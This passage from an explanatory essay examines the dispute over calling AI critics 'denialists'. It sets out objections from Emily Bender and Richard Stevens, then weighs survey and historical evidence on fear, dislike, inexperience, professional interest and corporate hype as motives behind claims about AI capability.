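Emily Bender objects that the label portrays critics as frightened, poorly informed or engaged in wishful thinking, when many of them have considered and rejected the industry's premises. Her first example is the essay in which Rosenberg argues with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers". Her second is a podcast interview in which the business professor Ethan Mollick said that critics who call AI a scam that will go away are not taking part in the discussion of how to reduce its harms. Bender replies that she co-wrote the book *The AI Con* to draw attention to those harms, and that union organizers, teachers, artists, journalists and opponents of data centres are all taking part on their own terms.

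Mollick also wanted critics to devise demanding tests of what AI can do. Bender declined, saying it isn't her job to test companies' products or help prove how useful they are. She sees her job as helping people make better decisions about the technology. In her view, debating whether AI is real or inevitable accepts the companies' framing and distracts from questions about labour, data and regulation.

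Opposing a technology differs from denying its abilities. A union organizer may fight automation because the machine does the job well. However, some critics of the industry also make predictions about performance. Bender and Koller, for example, wrote in 2020 that text-trained models could not complete "Three plus five equals". People can test such a prediction whatever the critic thinks of the companies, and the result doesn't show whether the harms critics describe are real.

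In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens objects to the word on logical grounds. Combining dictionary definitions, he takes denialism to mean the systematic rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof. He accuses Rosenberg of shifting from this meaning to denial as a psychological reaction to something unpleasant. Stevens calls this "poisoning the well" because it lets a writer diagnose opponents without answering them. He also fears that the two camps will stop working together on ethics and on protection against criminal uses of AI.

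Stevens allows that some statements would be denialism, such as "AI doesn't exist", "LLMs are fake; nobody uses them" and "AI systems never improve". All contradict facts that anyone can check today. By his definition, the claim that language models will never match people at some task can't be denialism yet, because nobody has established the contrary. It could become denialism if a system matched people at the task and someone still said that no such system could.

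A name for the claim is still useful. "Never", "not by scaling alone" and "not yet" need different evidence, and coverage of the AAAI survey shows how easily people swap one for another. "Capability denial" can describe a claim without describing the person who made it, whereas "denialist" classifies the person and suggests a motive without identifying which claim to check. Critics use loaded labels too. Bender's essay calls its opponents "boosters" and "cheerleaders", which also suggest a motive.

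### Which motives have evidence behind them

Rosenberg's explanation, that people deny AI's abilities out of fear, has little support beyond his impression. Fear could just as well make people exaggerate what machines can do. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median respondent expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. This is hard to reconcile with widespread denial among the public, though these medians are compatible with a large minority who expect neither.

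The evidence that people dislike AI is much better. A 2025 Pew Research Center poll found about five Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited than concerned. But evidence that disliking AI leads people to doubt what it can do is missing. People may also be concerned because they believe AI is powerful enough to take jobs. A pollster could investigate by asking the same people, over several years, how they feel about AI and what they think it can do, and checking which opinion changes first.

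Lack of experience is another possible cause. A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, wrote in a comment on the 2025 LessWrong post that the most common objection from people on the street was that AI won't be very powerful. Another commenter suggested that people outside computing don't notice progress because they assumed machines could already do such things. Both ideas are plausible, but they rest on anecdotes. Researchers could test them by giving some people a month with a current model and comparing their later opinions with those of people who had no access.

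Among the possible causes of these opinions, professional interest has the best historical evidence. Olazaran's study of the perceptrons controversy documents how a rival school of AI benefited from reading Minsky and Papert's proofs as a verdict on all neural networks. Similar interests exist now. LeCun's company builds an alternative to language models, and IBM, which employs Rossi, has a research project combining neural networks with explicit rules. But researchers usually work on methods they already believe in, so the interest may result from the opinion rather than cause it.

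Companies, for their part, have a commercial interest in promising a great deal. In a 2025 AFP report published by Fortune, Barfield wrote that many researchers regarded company leaders' claims about imminent AGI as marketing, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI also tilts policy debates in the companies' favour. According to Best of AI's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* (2025), 79 per cent of respondents in the AAAI survey said that public perception of AI does not match its real capabilities and that this mismatch hinders research.

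The money at stake and researchers' distrust are both well documented. Neither shows that a particular executive exaggerated on purpose, since someone who sincerely expects AGI soon would also raise money to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same commercial reasons to boast when they announced their mathematical results in 2026, but a proof checker accepted the proofs.
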